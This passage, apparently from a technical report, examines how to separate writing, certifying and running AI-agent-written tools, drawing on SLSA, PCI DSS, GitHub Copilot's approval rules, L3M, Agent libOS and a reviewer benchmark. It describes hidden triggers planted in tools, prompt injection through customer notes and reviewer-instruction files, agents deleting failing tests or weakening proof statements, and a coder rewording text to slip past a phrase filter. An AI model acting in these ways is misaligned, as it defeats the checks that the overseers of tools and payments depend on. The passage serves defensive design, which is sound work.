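The strongest objection is that the author may know about a trigger that the reviewer missed. Suppose batch_refund accepts an optional reason for each refund and repays the full price of the order when the reason is blank. To a reviewer this could look like a clumsy default, but the author knows what it does and, as the runner, can leave the reason blank whenever it likes. Reviewers cannot be relied on to find such triggers. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, calls a malicious change that looks benign a "bugdoor" and places it outside the framework's scope.

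An honest author can cause a similar problem by accident. If agent 1 believes that its order lists never contain duplicates, it may write a program that doesn't check for them and then run it on a list that has some. The false belief then affects both the program and its input. A different runner might have removed the duplicates first.

However, approval fixes the code as long as the harness compares hashes before each run, so the author has no more power over the approved program than a stranger has. The harness can also limit the inputs. If the registry allows agent 1 to pass only order numbers from the list of 300 late parcels, and the payment service refuses anything above the delivery fee, agent 1 gains nothing by leaving the reason blank. A hidden trigger helps the runner only if some permitted input leads to a payment that the policy forbids.

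Separating the author from the runner protects only against triggers that the caller controls. A trigger can also depend on the data the tool processes. For example, an attacker who has planted an exception in the tool for orders with a certain phrase in the customer's note can place an order containing that phrase. Any agent that then runs the tool on a batch including that order will set off the trigger.

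The author also knows things another agent doesn't, for example that batch_refund was meant for late parcels and has no check for returned goods. An agent that takes over the tool will lack some of this knowledge unless the author writes it down and the new agent reads it.

For a tool with narrow inputs, letting the author run approved code seems a reasonable departure from the 1987 rule. It is arguably safer than letting the author certify the tool, which the rule permits, because a second party has at least read the program. The three rights should stay separate, however, for a tool whose caller can choose the payee or the amount. Such a tool has too many dangerous inputs for a limit to exclude them all, so whoever approves the tool has to catch every trigger.

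### Change control for code that people write

Software firms have also had to decide how to divide these rights among their own programmers. Their rules govern changes to shared code, so the comparison is inexact. Approving a change before it enters the official version corresponds to certifying a tool, and access to the production systems is closest to the right to run one.

Control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires each organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights accordingly. It does not prescribe a particular division, so several of the five could satisfy it.

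The payment-card industry's rules are more specific. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), which applies to firms that handle card data, requires test and production environments to be separate, with access controls to keep them so (reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*). It also separates staff roles between the two environments so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed" (reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*). The stated purpose, reproduced on the compliance site Securitm, is to catch errors and to make fraud harder, because two people would have to collude to hide it.

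Much like the 1987 rule, Requirement 6.5.4 keeps the author away from production but does not name the approver. Another part of the standard helps fill this gap by requiring that, where a firm reviews code by hand, someone other than the author does the review. Together the two requirements push a firm towards keeping all three rights separate. According to WithPCI, a firm where a few people fill several roles may reach the same goal through additional procedural controls.

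By contrast, the highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a line of code that the organisation guards as official. The two can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. This prevents a single party from both creating and certifying code. It does not restrict who runs the code afterwards, so either the author or a reviewer may run it.

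Two further conditions in SLSA would help with batch_refund. The approval must cover the final revision, so a change made during the review needs review as well. Approval also holds only for a specific context, such as one branch of one repository, so moving approved code elsewhere requires another review. A refund tool certified for late parcels would likewise need a new certificate before it handled returned goods.

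SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent cannot count as one of the two trusted persons, and code that it writes needs two human reviewers. However, an organisation may permanently excuse a "trusted robot" from a policy, for example by letting it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses, and bots that move code between repositories. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and a codebase that no single person can influence. A coding agent might technically meet that condition, since its software can be fixed and well guarded, but anyone who writes text that it reads may be able to influence the code it produces. The definition suits robots whose behaviour depends on their code, so it would be a mistake to extend the exception to an agent that follows written requests.

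Google applies its check later, when a program is about to start. Borg runs jobs on Google's servers, and Binary Authorization for Borg can require that a job's code has passed review and come from a verified build. This separates authors from certifiers, as in SLSA, and enforces that separation when the job starts. The check alone does not stop an author from starting a job that uses approved code.

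### GitHub's rules for coding agents

GitHub, which stores a large share of the world's software, has an agent called Copilot cloud agent. A developer gives it a task, and it returns a pull request, which is a proposed change that needs approval before anyone merges it into the main code. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can push code only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", so it cannot write to the main branch directly.

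GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in a repository that requires approvals, approval from the developer who asked for the change does not count, and another reviewer must approve it. In effect, GitHub treats the developer and the agent as one author. This closes a loophole that SLSA describes, in which someone who controls a bot account and a personal account proposes a change from one and approves it from the other. SLSA suggests barring bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews. GitHub instead lets the bot contribute but prevents both the bot and the developer who asked for the change from certifying the merge. The rule has no effect if the repository requires no approvals.

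Code can run before the merge too. Many repositories use GitHub Actions, which runs scripts called workflows to build, test or deploy each proposed change. Workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so starting one on the agent's branch can run unreviewed code with real credentials. By default, workflows on that branch wait until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises that person to inspect the changes first, especially any to the workflow files.

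The label is accurate, because whoever clicks both certifies the code for this limited purpose and runs it, which the 1987 rule forbids. The safeguard is also looser than the one on merging. Microsoft lists only write permission as a condition for clicking, and the developer who set the task already has that, because the agent ignores anyone without it. So the developer, whom GitHub bars from approving the merge, can apparently approve the test run. If the developer counts as the author, as the merge rule implies, one person again holds all three rights while the workflow runs.

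An administrator can remove even this step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting in March that starts the workflows without human approval, because waiting slows down testing and correction. GitHub warns in its documentation that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. With the setting on, the agent starts its code by pushing it, and certification comes afterwards or not at all. This is tolerable for workflows that only run tests on invented data. If a workflow can deploy batch_refund or call the payment service, the rule about merging protects very little, because the money may have moved before the reviewer opens the file.

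Restrictions on the right to certify have been loosening as well. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot code review could automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Days later, GitHub let Copilot code review submit approvals that count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This feature is off by default, and an administrator can limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels the approval, which protects against edits after review, like SLSA's condition on the final revision.

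GitHub describes the result as equivalent to a teammate's approval, and its instructions make no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. A repository that needs one approval could therefore merge a change that one Copilot service wrote and another approved. If the administrator has also switched off the wait for workflows, a person only has to press the merge button between the request and the merge. The author and the certifier are nominally different principals, though it is unclear whether two services built on similar models really count as separate. Their separation is also doubtful because, according to GitHub, the coding agent by default gets a "second opinion" from Copilot code review while it is still working and tries to resolve the problems the review finds. If the same reviewer then approves the finished change, the author has already revised the code to satisfy its certifier.

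The security organisation OWASP is stricter about who may approve. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers not to substitute an AI's approval for human review, and to give every AI-written change a human owner. It also warns that tests written by the agent that wrote the code provide "no independent assurance", since agents sometimes delete a failing test or write one that accepts the faulty behaviour. OWASP requires a human to approve, while GitHub requires approval from another account. A developer working alone could meet OWASP's requirement by reading the agent's code carefully, and a second Copilot service could meet GitHub's. It would be sensible to require both for a program that pays refunds.

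The author can also influence the reviewer without holding any right to certify. Repositories often contain files with instructions for Copilot's reviews. GitHub notes that Copilot reads these files from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to them before merging. A pull request for batch_refund could therefore add an instruction to treat refunds above the price paid as intentional, and the reviewer would then judge the program by a policy its author had written. OWASP advises treating such files as security-critical and requiring explicit approval for any change to them. On GitHub, an administrator can leave them off the list of files that Copilot may approve, so that a person has to look at any change to them.

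## Creating: letting an agent write tools without giving it new authority

When agents write tools faster than anyone can review them, the main alternative to prior approval is to let an agent write any tool and use it at once, while the harness limits the tool to what its author could already access. Suppose agent 1 may already refund the 300 late orders one at a time. A program that refunds them in a loop makes the agent faster but doesn't give it access to any new order, account or machine.

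The author then holds two of the three rights, to create the tool and to run it. The harness does a small part of the certification by checking what the tool can reach, but it doesn't check whether the refunds are correct. Two systems from 2026 work this way. Amazon's L3M examines a program before admitting it, while Tsinghua University's Agent libOS examines each request a running program makes.

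### How L3M admits a program

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness written in Lean 4, a language in which programmers can also state claims about a program and have the computer check proofs of those claims. The agents write their tools in Lean as well.

A person writes a grant that sets the first agent's authority, such as which folders it may use, which network hosts it may contact and whether it may start other agents. When the agent starts, the harness creates one capability token for each authority in the grant. The network token, for example, contains the list of permitted hosts. Every operation on the outside world requires the matching token as an input, so a tool without a network token cannot express a network request.

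An agent adds a tool by saving a Lean file in its own folder. In one of the paper's examples, the program counts the TODO comments in a code base. The next time the agent starts, the harness puts the file through three checks:

- **Form.** The file must be a single expression in a restricted vocabulary, which offers no way to construct a token or call the operating system directly. Everything the program refers to must be safe too, which rules out unsafe code, extra axioms and Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The harness checks the file's shape before compiling it, because compiling Lean source can itself run code, and a later refusal could not undo the effects.
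- **Type.** The program must declare the classes of effect it uses, such as reading files or contacting the network, as part of its type. Eisenach and colleagues call this list the footprint. Eleven classes are available, and a program that fetches a web page without declaring the network class does not compile.
- **Footprint.** The agent's tokens must cover everything in the footprint. If they don't, the harness never offers the tool to the model.

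A program that passes is called a "sealed program". When it runs, it receives the agent's tokens but never the grant. The code that carries out each operation checks the token's scope again, for instance by comparing a web address with the permitted hosts. A person can read the footprint instead of the program to see what kinds of things a tool may access.

A sealed program cannot start a shell, build other software or call a language model directly. This avoids the loophole that an approved interpreter such as run_python opens. The program can start other agents if its author is allowed to, but only under grants no wider than the author's.

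That last ability is useful against prompt injection. Eisenach and colleagues describe a sealed program that gives a bug report to a fresh agent with an empty grant and asks it one question. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A refund agent could use the same method to check whether a customer's note reports a late parcel. If instructions in the note took over the fresh agent, that agent would have no authority to misuse. Its reply could carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, provided the timing revealed nothing. The reply could still be a false "yes", and the protection would be lost if the refund agent also read the note.

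### What L3M proves about these checks

The proofs cover individual checks. They show that a program the harness accepts contains no forbidden kinds of syntax and directly names only things on the admitted list. Another proof shows that the harness creates only tokens that the grant confers.

The larger claim, that a malicious program cannot escape its limits, rests on an argument and tests. It assumes that the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and the code that carries out the operations all behave correctly. A checker that runs with every build, rather than a theorem, stops other code from forging tokens. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that a malicious Lean file is harmless while the harness loads it. This gap is the most worrying because loading is when text that an attacker may have influenced first reaches the trusted compiler.

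The value of a proof also depends on who controls the theorem. L3M's source is a Lean program that an agent could work on. The build will fail if the agent's change makes a theorem false, but not if the agent weakens the theorem's statement to fit the change. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want a party other than the agent making the improvements to control the specification.

Type checks of this kind don't require Lean. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write in a restricted form of Scala 3, a general-purpose language whose compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities the value uses. Before code runs, the compiler rejects it if it uses an undeclared capability. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model may be entirely hostile, but they trust the compiler, the library of capabilities and the software that runs the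 checked code. Their system can also require that a function hold no capabilities, so that it can compute on a confidential contract but can't send it anywhere. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same feature of Scala, and lets generated code use a capability only if the surrounding program already makes it available at that point.

### Agent libOS and its six conditions

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, starts from the many ways in which an agent changes after deployment. It can write a tool, load a skill, start a child process or restore a saved state, and each of these widens its action surface, the set of actions the model can request. Zhang's rule is that a wider action surface must never by itself widen the agent's authority over existing resources. Write A for the action surface, C for the agent's capabilities over resources that already exist or lie outside the system, and Δ⁺ for an expansion.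 The rule is then

Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺C

where the struck-through arrow means "does not imply". The rule covers only existing resources, because an agent that creates a new object needs some right to use it. People and the host software can still widen C, but only by a deliberate decision.

To enforce the rule, the runtime admits an operation only if six conditions hold together. When batch_refund asks to pay a customer 4.99 euros, they would be these:

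- The process that makes the request is running.
- It holds a capability for refunds at the payment service.
- The ceiling for the current task, where the host has set one, permits refunds.
- A fixed policy allows the payment, or a person approves it.
- The request fits within the process's budget.
- The request goes through a specific operation with defined inputs, which checks exactly what it will affect.

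No condition can substitute for another. A manager who clicks "approve" cannot make up for a missing capability, whereas in a harness that relies on confirmation prompts, that click may be the only check. Separate conditions use data labels to control where information may go.

Agents write their tools in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. The runtime gives the code one entry point to the system, named libos.syscall, and rejects programs that import other code. Every message through the entry point must fit a fixed format. It then reaches the same operations, under the same six conditions, as a request from a built-in tool. Agent libOS can therefore accept a program that contains a forbidden request and refuse the request when it arrives. L3M catches an undeclared class of effect before the program starts, but it also waits until the call to check details such as the exact host. The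 timing matters for a batch because, if a request is refused at order 150, half the customers have already been paid.

Agent libOS also deals with part of the double-payment problem. The runtime records each call to an outside service before making it. If it crashes before learning the result, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the call. This would not stop a retry that the agent had written into batch_refund, because the runtime would treat the second payment as a new request. A capability that permits only a fixed number of uses could stop it.

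Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks in which a script replaced the model's choices. Some of the tasks tried to gain authority by writing tools, starting child processes or reusing saved states. Agent libOS completed all 33 and passed every safety check. It allowed all 119 permitted attempts, and none of the 119 effects it performed was unauthorised. A simple wrapper that called each tool directly passed the safety checks on only 39.4% of the tasks, and 20 of the 29 effects it performed were unauthorised. A wrapper with a confirmation step did no better on safety. Zhang deliberately kept these comparison systems simple, so they illustrate what the missing parts do but are poor evidence about commercial harnesses.

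Removing single parts of Agent libOS made less difference. One unauthorised effect in 120 got through without the rule that a child process gets no more authority than its parent, and 2 in 121 got through without the isolation between processes' stored data.

In another 12 runs, a real model chose the actions, and all 12 were safe and successful. Three of them used a simulated customer portal, where the agent had to issue one partial refund and ignore an instruction planted by a customer. This task is close to the refund agent's job, but three runs with one model are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work.

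Zhang acknowledges several limits. Agent libOS runs inside an ordinary Python process, and its controls on TypeScript are neither a proof of confinement nor an operating-system sandbox. Trusted extensions and approved native programs can act outside its checks. Planted text can still change the model's plan and lead it to a harmful action that the task permits.

### Why grants should only narrow

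Limiting a tool to its author's authority achieves little if the author's authority can grow. An agent that starts other agents, passes rights to them and receives rights in return might reach the payroll account through a long series of steps, each of which the rules allow. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could rule this out in advance.

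They modelled protection as a table. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a process or an agent, and each column to an object, such as a file. The cell P[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has over object o. A command changes the table by first testing whether certain rights are present, then carrying out a fixed sequence of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, a command might check that an agent owns a file and then enter "read" in another agent's cell for that file.

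A starting table Q₀ is unsafe for a right r if some sequence of commands can end with one that enters r in a cell that did not contain it. This definition is useful only after removing the trusted subjects from the table, because otherwise an owner who is free to hand out r makes every table unsafe.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of cells. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof builds the machine out of rights:

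- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. This keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, which the subject at the machine's current position holds over itself.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters new ones. When the machine reaches the end of the tape used so far, the command also creates a subject.

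The right that stands for the final state then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could detect every possible leak could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Commands that create subjects or objects supply the endless tape by letting the table grow. Without them, whether a right can leak is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the time needed to decide it probably grows exponentially. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one primitive operation. In that case, the shortest sequence leading to a leak has at most g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1 steps, where g is the number of kinds of right and |S₀| and |O₀| count the original subjects and objects. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too restricted to be of practical interest. Tripunitara and Li, in *The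 Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this case is.

Agents that write tools and start helpers routinely create objects and subjects, so the result applies to their harnesses in general. But as Harrison and colleagues stressed, it does not rule out proving a particular system safe. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that same year whose security an algorithm could decide in time proportional to the system's size.

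One way to keep safety decidable is to let an agent give a child only rights that it holds itself. If G₀ is the first agent's grant, the next agent's grant G₁ lies within G₀, G₂ lies within G₁, and so on for any number of agents. Checking G₀ is therefore enough to find out whether any of them could ever reach payroll. The Turing machine cannot run under this rule, because to change state it has to enter a right for the new state that no subject held before. The rule doesn't show which agents will end up with which rights, but an upper limit on their rights is enough for safety.

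In L3M, when an agent asks to start a child with a wider grant than its own, the harness refuses the request rather than trimming it to fit. No agent can issue a grant to itself. The harness applies the same principle to model calls. If an agent with a limit of L calls lends its children budgets c₁, c₂ and so on, those budgets plus what it has left total at most L. The proof of this bound covers one round of lending, not a whole run.

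Eisenach and colleagues proved that a descendant agent's access stays within the first agent's stored grant plus the branches and mailboxes of the descendant's ancestors. The stored grant alone is not the limit, even for the first agent's children, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches of the code repository, which the parent's stored grant does not list. The theorem no longer applies once a person issues a new grant partway through. This is unavoidable, since a person must be able to give an agent more authority, but it means that the weak point of a narrowing system is whoever can act as that person.

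### Wrong refunds within the grant

Nearly everything that went wrong with batch_refund, including the double payment and the planted exception, happened within its author's authority. Eisenach and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker has injected an instruction and that the model obeys it fully. Their checks limit how far the damage can spread, but the attacker can still use everything in the grant.

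L3M's rules about review make this more serious for payments. The harness treats an action as "tame", and runs it without review, if it can undo the action or if a token limits the action's reach in advance. Sending a web request counts as tame because the network token lists the permitted hosts, even though nobody can undo the request. If a person had listed the payment service as a permitted host, a sealed batch_refund that needed only the network class would also be tame, and it could pay out any sum the service accepted without review.

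An obvious response is to make grants more precise. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tools is too coarse for a tool like send_money, because the model can still choose any recipient. It therefore fixes the exact value of each sensitive argument for a single use, following a plan that a separate model writes without seeing untrusted text.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds limits on how often an agent may use a permission. Both the user's list and the application's own list must allow an action, and a failed attempt counts towards the limit, so an agent that may send a report once cannot send it again after a timeout. These limits are easy to get wrong. For example, an agent may be allowed to refund order B once and order A once, with the harness checking the permission for B first. If someone widens that permission to cover A as well, a refund of A uses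 it up and leaves none for B, yet the agent can now refund A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues give this example with deletions instead of refunds. Their software can check that a change to the limits keeps every existing workflow running, but a change that passes can still be unsafe. When they raised the limit on sending a report, every workflow kept running, but the agent could also send the report a second time.

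A grant that excluded every wrong refund would be about as hard to write as a correct refund program. To fix the recipient and amount of all 300 refunds in advance, someone has to work out who is owed what, which is the job batch_refund was supposed to do. Shivakumar and colleagues note that enforcement cannot supply a requirement missing from the policy. In practice, a grant can set a few simple limits, such as capping each refund at the delivery fee, and the tool's correctness within those limits needs another kind of check.

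### When a more privileged agent calls the tool

Whether a tool stays within its author's access also depends on who calls it. Suppose the retailer's finance agent, which can pay suppliers as well as customers, finds batch_refund in the registry and calls it. If the program runs with the caller's authority, code written by agent 1 can reach the supplier accounts, which neither agent 1 nor the customer whose note influenced it could access.

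Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how mixed authority caused trouble at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

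The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

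In Hardy's case the program had more authority than its user, but when the finance agent calls batch_refund, it gives its own authority to a program that somebody else wrote. Hardy mentions this as the companion problem, the Trojan horse. An agent can face both problems. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses its user's authority to act on text from a web page or an email.

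Hardy proposed using capabilities, which both identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not have caused the damage. The finance agent could likewise pass batch_refund a token for the late orders and the refund service, without passing on its token for supplier payments.

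L3M avoids much of the problem by keeping sealed programs on the branch of the agent that wrote them. If someone copies the agent to try another approach, the copy inherits the programs, but under a grant no wider than the original's. In Agent libOS, too, a newly written tool belongs to a single process. A shared registry lacks this protection and needs a substitute. The harness could store the author's grant with each tool and run the tool only with rights that both author and caller hold. The list of data in a Clark–Wilson certificate similarly limits the tool, whoever calls it. Either measure will sometimes block a legitimate wider use, and the caller will then need someone to certify the tool for it.

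### What L3M costs in completed work

Eisenach and colleagues used Terminal-Bench to measure the effect of restricting authority on performance. The benchmark gives an agent a task in a computing environment and grades the result with that task's own tests. They chose 37 tasks and ran every configuration three times on each, always with Claude Opus 5 as the model. They compared against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with all its permission checks switched off. In the table, pass@3 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the three attempts, and the other columns are averages over successful attempts.

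| Configuration | Pass@3 | Model calls | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputes rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M with only undoable or bounded tools | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| The same without self-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

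The gap of 32.5 percentage points between unrestricted Claude Code and L3M's restricted tools overstates the effect of restriction. More than half of the gap was present even when L3M had a shell and no review. Eisenach and colleagues caution that they have not tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or context handling against any benchmark, whereas the makers of a commercial harness would. L3M also used far more tokens than Claude Code for a similar number of model calls, with or without the shell, which suggests that the harness is the cause. The choice of tasks may also favour Claude Code, because Eisenach and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Code had finished in a median time of an hour or less in an earlier public run.

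The fairer comparison is within L3M, where taking away the shell cut pass@3 from 41.7% to 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the restricted tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does. Counting single attempts, the share is just over half, since successes fell from 34 to 18. Either loss is heavy for a coding agent. A refund agent that works through a few fixed services would probably lose less, since it has little need for a shell.

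Self-written programs added very little. The difference between 27.0% and 24.3% is one task out of 37, which could easily be chance. Only five of the 18 successes used such programs, although Eisenach and colleagues had not adjusted the system prompt to encourage them. The benchmark is also a poor test of saved tools, which help most when the same job recurs often, as it did at Amazon's loading dock.

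L3M can instead keep the shell and review each use of it. A second, cheaper model classifies each call as safe or unsafe based on the command and the agent's stated reason. The agent can go ahead with a safe call. If the call is classified as unsafe, the agent can defend it, choose another method or give up. If the agent and the reviewing model still disagree after another round, a person decides. For the benchmark, Eisenach and colleagues set that decision in advance to always yes in one configuration and always no in the other.

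The reviewer eventually judged about 90% of the shell calls safe. The agent switched to a restricted tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the call in another 2%, while 2.4% ended in a dispute for a person to settle. Each review took about 2.6 extra model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. A whole attempt used roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, though some of those tokens came from the cheaper model. The success rate hardly changed, so review avoided the drop in completed work that the restricted tools had caused. Eisenach and colleagues still do not regard review as a security boundary, because a reviewer can be wrong and the agent's stated reason can leave out important information.

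Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in performance when agents write capability-checked Scala. This is compatible with the L3M result, because the Scala agents could still express most of their work as code, while L3M's restricted agents lost the shell and could replace it only with a narrow form of program. The performance loss seems to come less from checking what generated code can access than from how little the permitted language can do.

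## Certifying: what tests, reviewers and proofs establish about agent-written code

A grant can limit how much batch_refund pays, but someone still has to certify that it pays the right customers. The retailer could rely on tests, code review by a person or model, or a mathematical proof, and these give very different amounts of assurance.

### What a certifier has to show

Under C2, a program that starts with valid data must leave it valid. For a tool T, this means T(S, x) is valid for every valid state S of the data and every input x that the certificate permits. In the refund example, S includes the orders, the ledger and the payments already made, and x is the list of order numbers.

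No procedure can decide, for arbitrary code, whether a program might pay the same refund twice. For any program P that makes no payments, one can build a refund tool that pays for one late order, runs P to the end, and then pays for the same order again. The tool pays twice if and only if P finishes, so a certifier that could always tell whether a program might pay twice could also tell whether P ever finishes. That is the undecidable question on which Harrison and colleagues based their proof. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same limit applies to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

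So any certifier that always reaches a verdict will approve some bad tools or reject some good ones. Unless the retailer restricts its agents to a small refund language, it has to choose which error to accept.

### What passing tests establish

A test checks one state and one input. If batch_refund correctly handles 200 test orders, randomly sampled from those it will process in use, its error rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence (the bound is roughly 3/n for n tests without a failure). An error rate just under that bound would still mean about four wrong refunds on 300 late parcels. The bound may not hold if live orders differ from the test orders, and an agent often tests a tool only on the task it has just done.

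In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how well agent-written tools work on new inputs. They gave agents sequences of 11 tasks, such as decoding an unfamiliar data format, and let them save tools along the way. A program checked the agents' answers but not their tools. The researchers then ran each tool on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen, and 215 of the 222 tools failed on every input. Many of these failures would be hard to notice, because the tools returned wrong values without crashing on about half of the difficult inputs.

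The hidden tests were possible to pass, since human-written programs for the same jobs passed all of them and the agents produced a perfect tool for one job. But the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current models. In a separate trial with a larger Claude model, the agent got 95% of a session's tasks right, but its tool for decoding one format failed on every hidden input for that format.

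Another reason correct answers were poor evidence about the tools is that many of them may not have depended on a new tool. Agents that could not write tools got about a third of the tasks right, about the same as agents that could. The hidden tests also covered everything a tool was supposed to do, while the agent had fitted its tool to one task. Some of the tools may have failed because the task included too little information about what the tool had to do, just as Amazon's written procedure left out field names.

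### The auto_research pipeline

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, cites that benchmark as a reason to check the tools themselves. Zhou's system, auto_research, analyses X-ray observations of black holes and writes the analysis programs it lacks. A new tool goes through four stages:

- **Writing.** A lead agent writes a brief, and a coding agent writes the program and its tests.
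- **The gate.** Seven automatic checks run on the submission. They confirm, for example, that the tests pass, that a second run gives the same outcome, and that the program records its outputs. They also look for signs of invented data, including phrases such as "placeholder" and "for now".
- **Review.** A model from a different provider reads the brief, the code and the gate's report. It judges whether the code follows the brief and whether the tests are adequate. Zhou chose a different provider because models tend to favour their own output and related models may share blind spots.
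- **Promotion.** If the gate and the reviewer both approve, the pipeline commits the tool to a working branch. A person then decides whether to promote it to the trusted branch, which the running pipeline cannot reach.

The coder normally has five submissions to get a tool approved. If they all fail, the agents can report that the tool is unavailable, and they are told they will not be penalized for this. An operating-system sandbox blocks all the agents from accessing the gate and review code, so they cannot loosen the checks.

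This keeps the three rights apart, because one agent writes the tool, the gate and another model certify it, and analyst agents run it. But the analysts can use a tool as soon as it reaches the working branch, before a person has looked at it. An astronomer can withdraw a wrong result, but a retailer with the same arrangement would already have paid the wrong refunds, so it would need to have a person approve each tool before its first live run.

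### What the gate and the reviewer caught

To test the checks, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and submitted each one as if the coder had written it. Another 69 changes with no planted defect served as controls. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by gate | Stopped by reviewer | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
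| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Built to get past the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** | **18** | **46** | **1** |

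The gate stopped 18 defects, the reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47, and one reached a commit. When Zhou ran the benchmark without the reviewer, 46 defects reached a commit.

Zhou planted four errors that produced wrong results, including a confusion of degrees with radians, and tried each one twice, once with a test that exposed it and once with a test that missed it. The gate stopped all four when the test exposed the error and none when the test missed it. An automatic gate that runs the author's tests catches a wrong result only if those tests expose it, and a coder that overlooks an error will probably also fail to test for it.

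The gate's scan for suspicious phrases was weak in a different way, because a check on wording does little against an author that can rephrase. In one real session, the gate rejected a test file for containing the word "synthetic". The coder reworded the text but kept the hand-picked test values, and the reviewer approved them, although the lead had earlier told the coder that a test must never generate data. The values did no harm in this case.

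Switching off either the scan or the tests made no difference to safety, because the reviewer caught everything that the missing check would have stopped. The gate is still useful because it takes little compute and makes some reviews unnecessary. It also gives the same result each time, unlike the reviewer. In both of these later runs, the reviewer rejected the package that contained the one defect missed in the main run.

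These results probably overstate how well the reviewer finds errors. Eleven of the 15 wrong results that the tests missed came from objections that other GPT models had raised as reviewers in earlier work. The benchmark therefore includes many errors that models of this family had already shown they could find, and it is a weaker test of errors they tend to overlook.

### The price of a strict reviewer

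The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, which contained no planted defect, mostly because it considered their tests incomplete. Zhou found that most of its objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code.

At these rates, an approval is much more informative than a rejection. Suppose one new tool in ten is bad. Out of 100 tools, the reviewer would reject nearly all of the 10 bad ones and about 52 of the 90 good ones, so only about one rejection in six would be of a bad tool. Of the 38 or so tools it approved, fewer than 1% would be bad. A retailer that has time to send tools back for more work should be happy with this, because a false rejection leads to a revision, whereas the retailer can lose money it will never recover if a bad tool is approved.

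Strict review sometimes blocks a tool entirely instead of just forcing a revision. In one complete analysis, the reviewer rejected all five submissions of a tool over faults such as reusing old output files. The agents reported that they lacked the tool, and recovered only eight of the 14 measurements they were meant to reproduce.

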